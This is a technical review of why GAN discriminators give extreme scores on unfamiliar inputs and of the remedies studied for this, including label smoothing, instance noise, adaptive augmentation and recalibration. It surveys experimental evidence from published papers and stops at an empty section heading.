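In their 2014 proof of the formula for D*, Goodfellow and colleagues note that D need not be defined outside the two supports. This is harmless in their theory because neither network's loss depends on D's scores there. In a real network, however, all scores depend on the same weights, so each update that improves D on familiar inputs also changes its scores on unfamiliar ones, in directions the loss doesn't control.

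Densities that are tiny instead of zero cause much the same problem. Suppose the generated samples follow a bell curve centred at −1 with standard deviation 1, and the real data follow one centred at 1. If the real curve also has standard deviation 1, the logit of D* at x is 2x. If its standard deviation is 0.9 instead, the logit changes by less than 0.4 between −1 and 3, where at least 95% of the real data lie. But at x = 30, the logit changes from 60 to about −39. A small error in D's fit to the data could therefore move its output there from almost 1 (real) to almost 0 (fake). D would need samples from that far out to show which logit is right, and it practically never gets any.

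### Linear extrapolation

If the loss doesn't determine D's scores on unfamiliar inputs, the network's design does. Goodfellow warned in 2016 that deep networks tend to extrapolate linearly and so make extremely confident predictions, especially on inputs constructed to mislead them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a precise version for ordinary classifiers. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has three steps:

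1. The units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one that it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one forever.
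3. In that last region, the gap between any two class scores changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie, one class pulls ahead without limit and its probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

A discriminator is equivalent to a two-class classifier in which one of the two logits is always 0, so the condition requires only that D's logit isn't constant in the region. Suppose the logit is 0 at some point and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance. D's output probability is 0.5 at that point, 0.993 after ten units and 0.99995 after twenty.

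Many discriminators meet the theorem's assumption about network design. The 2014 discriminator used maxout units, which return the largest of several linear functions and are therefore piecewise linear. The theorem also covers convolutions, skip connections and leaky ReLU, which is common in later discriminators. It doesn't directly cover layers that compare the samples in a batch, such as minibatch standard deviation, because these aren't piecewise linear.

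The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, and they tested how much of the effect remains. They scaled up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

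Ordinary unfamiliar images gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. With ten classes, a classifier with no evidence should give each class 0.1. Hein and colleagues then searched around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The average confidence rose to 1.000, although the images still looked like noise.

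That search is more relevant to GANs, because a generator is also trained by following a network's gradient towards higher scores. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier stays fixed during the search, while D keeps learning from G's outputs.

Some networks don't extrapolate linearly. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes a bump that fades with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives the classes almost equal probabilities far from all the examples, where the bumps vanish. A discriminator of this design would have a logit near 0 there and a score near 0.5.

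They also tried to teach ReLU classifiers low confidence by adding noise images to the training data, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the average confidence on noise to 0.100, but the search raised it to 0.985. Including the search in training lowered the post-search figure to 0.112. Confidence also fell from 0.800 to 0.263 on house numbers, but it stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs from other classes. Scaling the inputs far enough still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem implies.

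### When a perfect discriminator exists

D can also reach extreme scores because real and generated images are easy to separate. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the two supports are closed and bounded and do not touch, a perfect discriminator exists that gives G no gradient. Let δ be the distance between the supports. D can output 1 within δ/3 of the real support and 0 within δ/3 of the generated one, and change smoothly in between. The value function then reaches its maximum, zero. D is constant around every real and generated sample, so its gradient there is zero.

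Real and generated images probably meet this condition, or nearly meet it, because both lie on or near thin surfaces in the space of all images. The set of images a generator can produce can't have more dimensions than its latent code, and the face generator of Huang and colleagues turns 64 numbers into 196,608 pixel values. Two thin surfaces may cross, but generally only at places that a random sample almost never hits, like the points where two curves cross in a plane. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that even then, there is a perfect discriminator with zero slope at almost every sample.

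In their experiment with a frozen DCGAN, the new discriminators sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. In the best case, the gradient that G would have received under the minimax loss shrank by about five orders of magnitude over 4,000 updates. The theory predicts this shrinkage, because when D's output and slope are within ε of the perfect discriminator's, G's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M reflects how strongly G's weights affect its samples.

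With the non-saturating loss, the gradients grew and became noisier instead, and updates based on them clearly lowered sample quality. For a sample that D rejects, the gradient G receives through this loss includes almost the full slope of D's logit, which can be very steep. Arjovsky and Bottou also modelled the errors in D and in its slope as independent random noise and found that the updates would have infinite variance, though they concede that assuming independence is too strong.

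If the supports are separate, scores of 0 and 1 on the samples are correct and D isn't overconfident there. But D can also separate its training examples perfectly when the distributions overlap. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) argues that training on finite samples inevitably causes vanishing gradients. Even with a flawless generator, 1,000 real images and 1,000 generated ones would have no image in common, so a flexible enough discriminator could memorise which is which. D* would be 0.5 everywhere, so scores of 0 and 1 would be unjustified. Testing D on held-out images can distinguish the two cases, because memorisation doesn't help it classify images it wasn't trained on.

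When the real and generated data have separate supports, D's scores in the gap between them are arbitrary. Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, consider this a main reason GANs are unstable. Suppose all the real data are at 1 and all the generated samples at 0, and D's logit is 10 at the data and −10 at the samples. Between them the logit could rise steadily, which would push the samples towards the data. It could also stay flat until 0.9, which would give no push, or dip before it rises, which would push the samples away. The loss is the same for all three, so retraining D from different starting weights could send G in a different direction even if the data and samples stayed the same.

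### One-sided label smoothing

One way to handle an overconfident discriminator is to weaken it, for example by training it less. Goodfellow advises against this because the discriminator estimates the density ratio correctly only when it is close to optimal. *Physics-Constrained Generative Adversarial Networks for 3D Turbulence* (2022) reports that weakening the discriminator or strengthening the generator could be effective but limited what the GAN could achieve.

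Salimans and colleagues changed D's targets instead. Label smoothing, a technique from the 1980s, replaces the targets 1 and 0 with less extreme numbers. Let the target be 1 − α for real data and β for generated samples. D's contribution to the value function at one input becomes

$$a\big[(1-\alpha)\log y + \alpha\log(1-y)\big] + b\big[\beta\log y + (1-\beta)\log(1-y)\big]$$

The factors that multiply log y add up to (1 − α)a + βb, and all the factors together add up to a + b. By the same calculation as before, the best score is

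$$D^*(x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + \beta\,p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

In regions where only real data occur, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the logit grows, so the ideal logit is infinite. Smoothing the target for real data to 0.9 makes the ideal score 0.9 and the ideal logit ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The average loss in these regions is then about 0.33 at the ideal logit, 0.51 at a logit of 5 and 1.00 at a logit of 10, so excessive confidence raises D's loss. Goodfellow adds that smoothing never encourages D to misclassify, whereas penalties on large weights can.

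#### Why only the real targets change

Salimans and colleagues kept the target for generated samples at 0. Their reason is clearest where G produces many samples but real data are rare. The table gives D* at two such places. The generated density is 0.5 at both, but the real density is 0.0001 at one and 0.01 at the other:

| Target for real data | Target for generated samples | D* at real density 0.0001 | D* at real density 0.01 | Rise in logit |
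|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.16 |

Smoothing only the real targets lowers both scores by a tenth and hardly changes the difference in logits. Smoothing both the real and fake targets raises the score of a bad sample at the second place from 0.020 to 0.116. It also leaves the generator little to gain from moving samples towards the data, since the logit now rises by only 0.16 between the two places. Salimans and colleagues conclude that nothing would push erroneous samples closer to the data. Goodfellow warns that the generator would learn to make samples that resemble either the data or its own earlier samples.

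*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) disagrees in part, arguing that smoothing the targets for generated samples causes trouble with the minimax generator loss but not with the non-saturating one. The argument concerns the gradient with respect to D's logit, and the table is consistent with it, since the non-saturating loss still has a slope of about 0.88 at a score of 0.116. But G also depends on how the logit changes from one image to the next, and that change almost disappears with either loss.

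#### Results in practice

The turbulence researchers smoothed the targets for both real and generated samples, although they describe their method as one-sided. They drew the targets at random, between 0.875 and 1 for real samples and between 0 and 0.125 for generated ones. D's loss is linear in the target, so random targets have the same optimum as their averages, about 0.94 and 0.06. The researchers report that D became less confident but still classified samples accurately, and that the gradients for G did not weaken. Smoothing both sides therefore does not always ruin training, at least with targets this close to 0 and 1.

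*Forging new worlds* (2018), which generated images of galaxies, found no clear advantage from label smoothing. It drew real targets uniformly from a range centred on 1, such as 0.7 to 1.3. These targets average 1, so the ideal discriminator is the same as without smoothing. The experiment therefore tested the effect of noise in the targets and provides little evidence about targets that average less than 1.

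#### What smoothing leaves unchanged

One-sided smoothing limits only D's confidence that an input is real. Where only generated samples occur, the ideal score is still 0 and the ideal logit has no lower bound, so D can still become arbitrarily confident that G's samples are fake. Smoothing also changes the meaning of D's scores, because D* is 0.45 instead of 0.5 where the real and generated densities are equal.

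Label smoothing changes the targets of the training examples but adds no new examples, so the formula for D* is still 0/0 at an input where both densities are zero. If D's logit is 2.2 at the edge of the real data and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance beyond it, then ten units farther out the logit is 7.2 and the score is 0.999. Goodfellow presents smoothing as a way to prevent extreme extrapolation. It may help indirectly, because a network with smaller logits on its training examples may also have gentler slopes, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

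### Instance noise

Sønderby and colleagues object that label smoothing doesn't make the best discriminator unique. In the example with real data at 1 and generated samples at 0, smoothing lowers the ideal logit at the data to 2.2, but the logit in the gap between them can still rise, stay flat or dip. Smoothing penalizes all the previously near-optimal discriminators almost equally, so the direction in which G moves remains arbitrary.

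Their alternative, instance noise, adds random noise to every real and generated image before D receives it. In the example, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ turns the two points into overlapping bell curves. The logit of the optimal discriminator is then

$$\frac{2x-1}{2\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 0.5 this equals 4x − 2. D scores the generated point 0.12, and its logit rises at a constant rate towards the data. A logit that stays flat or dips in the gap now increases D's loss, because noisy examples fall there. Unlike label smoothing, the method doesn't distort D*, which is still the correct score for the noisy images.

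The noise must eventually shrink, or G will only learn to match blurred distributions. But if σ falls to 0.1 while the generated point is still at 0, D's logit there drops from −2 to −50, and D again gives the point almost no probability of being real. Sønderby and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the noise at a rate that keeps the optimal discriminator's loss constant, so that the noise shrinks only as the samples approach the data.

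They used GANs to sharpen low-resolution images. On ImageNet they reduced the noise steadily from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0 and could not train stably without it. They did not test the method on generating images from random codes.

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed nearly the same remedy and showed that, with it, G's gradient moves each sample towards nearby real examples and away from nearby generated ones. They also said that G's samples need noise during G's updates as well as D's. Clean samples lie on a thin surface that noisy ones almost never hit, so D's mistakes there don't increase its loss, and G could exploit them to produce meaningless images with high scores.

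High-dimensional noise makes the gradients vary widely, so averaging out the variation takes many samples. In *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) consider this too inefficient and instead approximate the effect of small noise with a gradient penalty.

Instance noise also doesn't make D moderate far from the data. Normally distributed noise can reach any input, so D* is defined everywhere, but its value can still be extreme. In the example with σ = 0.5, the ideal logit at x = 10 is 38. With images, the noisy examples stay close to the originals, so D still has to extrapolate to anything very different. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it a distance of about 22. Two images whose pixel values all differ by 0.3 are about 67 apart.

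## Tests of discriminators on data they were not trained on

The loss doesn't determine how extreme D's scores are on unfamiliar inputs, so only experiments can show this. Most experiments measure how often D is right or how well its scores separate two groups of inputs, neither of which shows how confident D is.

If D classifies 50 of 100 new real photographs as real, its accuracy on them is 50%. That is true whether its logits are 0.1 and −0.1 or 10 and −10, but only the larger logits would be a sign of overconfidence.

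The usual measure of separation, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), has the same limitation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. A value of 0.5 is chance level, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 means every outlier scores higher than every normal input. If D gives every normal input 0.991 and every outlier 0.990, the AUROC is 1 even though D scores the outliers as almost certainly real.

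### BigGAN on held-out photographs

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* and trained it on ImageNet. Training always collapsed eventually unless they constrained the discriminator so strongly that image quality suffered. The discriminator's loss approached zero before each collapse, so they suspected that it was memorising its training images.

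Brock and colleagues tested whether the discriminator memorises the training set by taking discriminators from before training collapsed and counting how many real photographs each one classified as real. The discriminators accepted more than 98% of the training images but only 50% to 55% of the validation images, regardless of the form of regularisation. The researchers concluded that the discriminator does memorise the training set. They don't regard this as a fault, because its role is to give the generator a useful learning signal, not to generalise. The generator did not seem to have memorised anything, since the training images closest to its samples were visibly different.

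The test measured D's accuracy but not its confidence. Brock and colleagues did not report the sizes of the scores, so D may have been unsure about the validation images, or it may have been confidently wrong about half of them.

They describe the validation result as no better than random guessing. But every image in the test was real, so the result is the share of real images that D accepts. A discriminator that accepted everything would get 100%.

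In a discussion of this point on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a discriminator that accepts only memorised images should accept close to 0% of new ones, so 50% is surprisingly high. Another replied that a coin flip would do equally well. The participant who had raised the question then suggested that D behaves nonsensically on anything outside the training set and G's output, and is right half the time by accident.

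gwern, who was working on another BigGAN at the time, offered a different picture. D may learn fuzzy patterns around each real image and push G away from smaller and smaller regions around it. gwern also doubted that memorisation explains everything. BigGAN trained stably on a much larger collection of 292 million photographs, but by gwern's estimate those runs used each image no more than four or five times. The participants proposed these explanations without testing them, and D's raw scores on the validation images would help to choose between them.

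### Confidence on held-out faces

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Throughout training, they plotted the distribution of the discriminator's logits for training images, held-out images and generated images.

The discriminator's logits for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart on either side of zero as it became more confident. FID began to worsen at about the point where the logits no longer overlapped enough, which happened earlier with smaller training sets. Meanwhile, the logits for held-out faces moved towards those for generated ones, and the discriminator's accuracy on the held-out faces fell.

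This drift is closer to the LessWrong participant's expectation that a discriminator which had memorised its training set would reject new real images. The two experiments used different networks and data, which may explain why BigGAN's discriminator accepted half of the new images. Neither experiment used out-of-distribution inputs.

Karras and colleagues turned the drift into a measure of overfitting:

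$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{validation}}]}{\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{generated}}]}$$

Here h is D's logit, averaged over a few hundred images of each kind. If the averages are 3 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images, then $r_v$ = 4/5 = 0.8. The value is 0 when D scores held-out images like training images, and 1 when it scores them like generated images.

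Measuring $r_v$ requires holding back real images from training, which is a drawback when there are few of them. Karras and colleagues therefore preferred a simpler measure, $r_t$, which is the average sign of D's logit on training images. If D accepts 80% of them, $r_t$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It depends only on whether D accepts each image, so it doesn't measure confidence directly.

### Adaptive augmentation

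The remedy that Karras and colleagues proposed is adaptive discriminator augmentation, which makes memorisation harder by altering images at random before D receives them. The alterations include flips, rotations, shifts and colour changes. Training works as follows:

1. The algorithm applies each alteration to each image with probability p, which starts at 0.
2. D receives only these processed images, whether real or generated, and G's gradient passes back through the alterations.
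3. After every four batches, the algorithm raises p slightly if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below 0.6.

G could learn to produce altered images. If the algorithm turned every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, D would receive the same mix of orientations whether G produced upright or upside-down faces, so training would not push G towards upright ones. If the algorithm rotates only 80% of the images in this way, 40% of upright originals stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other positions. G can match those proportions only by producing upright faces. In the experiments, G was unlikely to learn the alterations as long as p, the probability of applying them, stayed below about 0.8.

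The method greatly improved results on small datasets:

| Dataset | Training images | FID without augmentation | FID with adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in works of art | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | 50,000 | 6.96 | 3.49 |

FID is unreliable with so few real images, but a related score without that bias also improved on the three small datasets.

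With augmentation, the logits for real and generated faces continued to overlap, and G's gradients stayed detailed. Without it, D came to rely on only a few features, so G could produce images that made no sense in other respects. Making D smaller didn't prevent overfitting and generally worsened the results. Brock and colleagues also found that a smaller discriminator made BigGAN worse.

*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, slightly overstates the result when it reports that the method eliminated overfitting even on small datasets. With 2,000 faces, p rose past the safe limit, and FID began to worsen once p exceeded about 0.5. With 140,000 images, every kind of augmentation was harmful when applied at a fixed strength. The method reduces the discriminator's confidence on faces and altered faces, but the experiments don't show how the discriminator scores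 anything else.

### Calibration and recalibration

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether D's probabilities agree with observed frequencies. They gave a DCGAN discriminator a mixture of held-out real images and generated images and computed

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i \big(y_i - D(x_i)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i D(x_i)\big(1 - D(x_i)\big)}}$$

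where $y_i$ is 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. If D is calibrated, Z behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, suppose that half of 1,000 images are real and D gives every image 0.6. The numerator is 500 − 600 = −100, the denominator is about 15.5, and Z is about −6.5, which is far too large to be chance.

On CIFAR-10, Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98 over the first 60 passes through the data. For a calibrated discriminator, all 60 values should lie between −3.35 and 3.35 with 95% confidence, so D was badly calibrated even on the kinds of images it was trained on. Its scores were too high on average at some points in training (negative Z) and too low at others (positive Z).

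Z detects such a shift better than it detects overconfidence in both directions. Suppose D gives half the images 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.8, and the other half 0.01 when it is 0.2. The errors cancel on average, and Z would typically be around 4 in size regardless of the number of test images. The extreme values on CIFAR-10 must therefore come mainly from scores that were too high or too low overall, although overconfidence can magnify them by shrinking Z's denominator.

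Turner and colleagues needed calibrated scores because they used D to correct G's output after training. Their procedure repeatedly compares a current image with a new one from G:

1. Start with a real image as the current one.
2. Generate a new image and compute the density ratio D/(1 − D) for both images.
3. If the new image has the higher ratio, it becomes the current one. Otherwise, it replaces the current image with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the current image's ratio.
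4. After several hundred rounds, output the current image. If it is still the original real image, start again from a generated one.

With an ideal discriminator D and a reasonably good generator, the output follows the data distribution. Errors in D's probabilities distort the output distribution. For example, if the current image has a score of 0.5 and the new one should have 0.2, the new image should replace the current one 25% of the time. If an overconfident D gives the new image 0.05 instead, the replacement rate falls to about 5%.

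To recalibrate D, Turner and colleagues set aside some of the training data, such as 10%, and mixed it with an equal number of generated images. They then fitted a function that converts D's scores into the observed proportion of real images. After this correction, Z stayed between −2.91 and 3.60. The Inception score on CIFAR-10 was 2.88 for the DCGAN alone, 3.11 when the procedure used D's original scores, and 3.38 when it used the recalibrated ones. On a grid of 25 clusters, the procedure restored clusters that G had produced too rarely, so D can contain information about variety that G does not use.

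Recalibrating D's scores with an increasing function corrects their size but not D's ranking mistakes, because the order of the images stays the same. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) objects that methods of this kind still depend heavily on a nearly optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee.

Overfitting also makes such methods impractical, because a discriminator that rejects nearly every generated image leaves almost none to select from. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) makes this point about a similar procedure, which it applies to BigGAN and a Wasserstein GAN after retraining the last layer of each discriminator to estimate the density ratio.

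Turner and colleagues fitted and tested the correction only on real and generated images. They note that their purpose requires D to be accurate only on such images. The good Z values after recalibration therefore provide no evidence about out-of-distribution inputs.

### Unrelated data

In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) tested discriminators on inputs that were neither real nor generated. They independently trained four GANs on a single bell-shaped cluster of points in a plane, centred at (5, 5). They then trained each discriminator for another 10,000 steps so that it would form a clear boundary between real and generated points.

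The four discriminators learned different boundaries because each GAN's generator had ended up with a slightly different distribution. None of the boundaries enclosed the data, so points far from the cluster were on the same side as the real ones.

Choi and colleagues used this disagreement to detect outliers. If several discriminators give similar scores at the cluster and very different ones elsewhere, a high variance between their scores is a sign that an input is unfamiliar. They tested this idea on images with Wasserstein GANs, whose discriminators also received extra training after the generators stopped changing. The table shows AUROC for GANs trained on CIFAR-10, using either one discriminator's score or the variance across an ensemble:

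| Test images | One discriminator | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 0.572 | 0.744 |
| House numbers | 0.683 | 0.623 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.491 | 0.626 |
| Two kinds of random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 images, mirrored | 0.516 | 0.513 |
| CIFAR-10 images, upside down | 0.592 | 0.528 |

The single discriminator separated CIFAR-10 images perfectly from random noise but did little better than chance at separating them from photographs of other things. The ensemble did better than the single discriminator on faces and ImageNet photographs and worse on house numbers.

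Success on noise also depended on the training data. For a discriminator trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the AUROC was 0 for both kinds of noise, meaning that every noise image received a higher score than every picture of clothing. With MNIST digits, the AUROC was 0.939 for one kind of noise and 0.008 for the other. The same method placed noise at opposite ends of the scale, which is consistent with arbitrary extrapolation.

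The ensemble scores for Fashion-MNIST are less reliable. All eight are identical to scores that the same paper reports for a different kind of model, which is probably a copying error. The CIFAR-10 scores don't have this problem.

These results measure how discriminators rank inputs. A Wasserstein discriminator returns an unbounded score rather than a probability, so an AUROC of 0 means that noise scored higher than clothing, but it does not show how certain a probabilistic discriminator would have been.

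Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, found a similar difference between simple and complex data. They treated an input as an outlier if its score fell outside the range of scores for the training data. This looked promising on seven clusters of points in a plane. But when they trained a Wasserstein GAN on the digits 1 to 9, its discriminator could not separate zeros from the other digits.

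The trained GAN contained the information needed to detect zeros. Haloui and colleagues trained another network to find a latent code for each image and measured how well G could reproduce the image from that code. G reproduced zeros poorly, and the reconstruction error detected them well, with an average precision of about 97%. They quote Goodfellow's warning that a discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things".

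Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, explain why discriminators can still help detect anomalies. Generators often produce faulty samples, such as shirts with sleeves of different lengths. The discriminator learns to give these low scores, so it also gives low scores to real anomalies that resemble them. For a Wasserstein GAN, Han and colleagues proved that the best score at a generated point falls with its distance from the training images. The proof covers only points that the generator can produce, so it does not guarantee a low score for an anomaly that resembles none of the generator's mistakes.

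### A discriminator trained on magnetic spins

Mills and Tamblyn (2017), in *Phase space sampling and operator confidence with generative adversarial networks*, reported a more favourable result. They used the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, with an 8-by-8 grid of spins that each point up or down. The energy rises as more neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. They trained one GAN on low-energy arrangements, one on high-energy arrangements and one on a mixture. The discriminator also learned to predict the energy and magnetisation of each arrangement, and they used its real-or-fake output as a measure of confidence in those predictions.

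They then tested D on arrangements spread evenly over the whole range of energies. According to the main text, its output was highest at energies the training data covered and low elsewhere, as a user would want. The figure caption states the opposite, that average confidence was much higher at energies the training data did not cover. The caption is more likely to be wrong, because the main text repeats its claim and the paper's conclusion depends on it, but the contradiction weakens the evidence.

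"Low confidence" also has a different meaning in this study. D's output ran roughly from −1 for fake to 1 for real, so a low output meant that D classified the arrangement as fake. An output of −1 for everything unfamiliar would be a useful warning about the predicted energy, but it would still be an extreme score. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that discriminators usually accept unfamiliar inputs as real, but it isn't evidence that their scores are moderate.

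Some of the supposedly unfamiliar arrangements may also have appeared in training. G initially produced random spins, whose energy is usually near the middle of the range, and D learned to reject them, which may explain its low output there. D probably had to extrapolate at the far end of the range.

### Choosing a discriminator with real outliers

In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) showed that an ordinary GAN's discriminator can detect outliers well if researchers select it from the right point in training. They trained GANs on some classes of a dataset and tested whether the discriminator gave lower scores to images from the remaining classes. They trained on six of the ten classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, and on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

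During training they saved many versions of D and kept the one that best separated normal images from a validation set of real outliers. None of these outliers influenced D's weights. The table shows AUROC for discriminators that worked either on pixels or on features from a classifier trained on the normal classes:

| Dataset | D on pixels | D on classifier features |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.987 | 0.999 |
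| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.795 | 0.907 |

These scores are probably optimistic because, according to the paper, the same validation set was used both to choose D and to compute the reported results.

A stricter test used one outlier dataset to choose the discriminator and another to evaluate it. All 200 classes of TinyImageNet now counted as normal, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, house numbers, MNIST or street scenes. Across the twelve pairings of different outlier datasets, the AUROC averaged 0.944 for discriminators that took pixels as input and 0.980 for those that took features. However, a pixel discriminator chosen with CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of only 0.550 on MNIST digits, little better than chance.

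Without real outliers, Kong and Ramanan could not find a good way to choose a version of the discriminator D. Neither the last version nor the one with the lowest training error worked. How well D separated real images from generated ones did not predict how well it would separate real images from outliers, and longer training did not reliably help. Kong and Ramanan point out that a discriminator at equilibrium would be useless for detecting outliers because it could no longer tell real data from generated data. D can therefore gain and lose the ability to detect outliers during training.

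Choosing a good version of the discriminator was not always enough. Kong and Ramanan also tried to detect objects in street photographs that fell outside 19 known classes, such as pushchairs. The discriminator's AUROC was 0.549 on pixels and 0.709 on features. Adding real outliers to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.885. An ordinary classifier trained on the same outliers without a GAN reached 0.861, so the generated samples contributed much less than the real outliers.

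Kong and Ramanan chose AUROC partly because it doesn't depend on calibration. Their results show that a discriminator can rank unfamiliar images below familiar ones, but the scores for both could still be extreme.

### GANs that correct an ordinary classifier

Searches for GANs and overconfidence often lead to a different line of research, in which the overconfident network is an ordinary classifier and a GAN is part of the cure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images. Its loss was

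$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[-\log P(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x = G(z)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where P is the classifier's prediction, β sets the weight of the extra term, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same probability. The first term rewards correct answers on real images, and the second rewards equal probabilities on generated ones.

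G minimises the second term in addition to its usual loss. The usual loss pulls its samples towards the data, while the second term pulls them towards inputs where the classifier is unsure. The samples should therefore lie around the edge of the data, and the hope is that low confidence there will extend to all inputs farther away.

Lee and colleagues measured the share of indoor and outdoor scene photographs that the classifier could detect as unfamiliar while still accepting 95% of normal images. The share rose from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of house numbers and from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The discriminator helps to train the generator, but the results do not include its own scores on unfamiliar images, so the study is not evidence about whether discriminators are overconfident.

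The method doesn't fully fix the classifier's overconfidence either. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on two clusters in a plane, and trained it to give low-confidence predictions for outliers placed close around them. It still gave highly confident predictions at many points farther away, as Hein and colleagues' theorem on linear extrapolation suggests. Adding a "reject" class for the outliers worked better because the classifier could then extrapolate towards rejection, though Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that it always would.

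Vernekar and colleagues also found that G did not supply the outliers that the method needs. Lee and colleagues had demonstrated G's behaviour with a classifier already trained on suitable outliers. When Vernekar and colleagues trained all the networks together from the start, G's samples lay near the data but lacked diversity and covered only part of the data's edge. Lee and colleagues had also tried a reject class and found it less effective, which Vernekar and colleagues think may be due to this incomplete coverage.

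### When the generator can search for high scores

Tests on photographs, noise or digits use inputs chosen in advance, whereas a generator follows D's gradient towards whatever D scores highly. To test what happens when D can't respond, Brock and colleagues took a BigGAN from before its collapse, stopped updating D and continued to train G.

The quality of G's images collapsed immediately, and D's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. BigGAN uses the hinge loss, in which a generated image with raw score s adds 1 + s to D's loss whenever s is above −1. If most of the loss came from generated images, D gave these ruined images an average score of about 300, hundreds of times the score of 1 at which a real photograph stops adding to the loss.

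When the researchers froze G instead, D stayed stable and its loss slowly approached zero. The extreme scores therefore appeared only when G kept training and D could not be updated to correct its errors.

This experiment shows the size of D's errors, which the accuracy test on validation images does not. It resembles Hein and colleagues' search for images on which a fixed classifier is highly confident, except that the fixed network is a discriminator and its own generator does the searching. The experiment shows how far G can exploit a fixed discriminator, but not how often it does so when both networks are learning.

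## Whether an overconfident discriminator causes mode collapse

When Brock and colleagues stopped updating BigGAN's discriminator, the generator soon produced ruined images with enormous scores. In ordinary training D can correct such an error, but the correction may create a new one elsewhere. Mode collapse could then result from a repeating cycle:

1. D gives a high score to a region it has learned nothing about.
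2. G moves its samples into that region together.
3. D learns to reject the region, and its scores for other regions become wrong.
4. G moves its samples to one of those regions, and the cycle starts again.

Che, Li and colleagues (2016) made an early version of this argument in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*. They argued that GANs miss modes because the shape of trained discriminators in high-dimensional spaces can push the generator's samples in the wrong direction.

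G can also jump between modes when D makes no error. In the earlier two-mode example, the ideal score of 1 for the missing mode B is extreme but correct, and it can still lead G to move every sample to B if D responds too late. Overconfidence is therefore not necessary for collapse, but it may make collapse more likely or more severe.

### High scores for unfamiliar inputs

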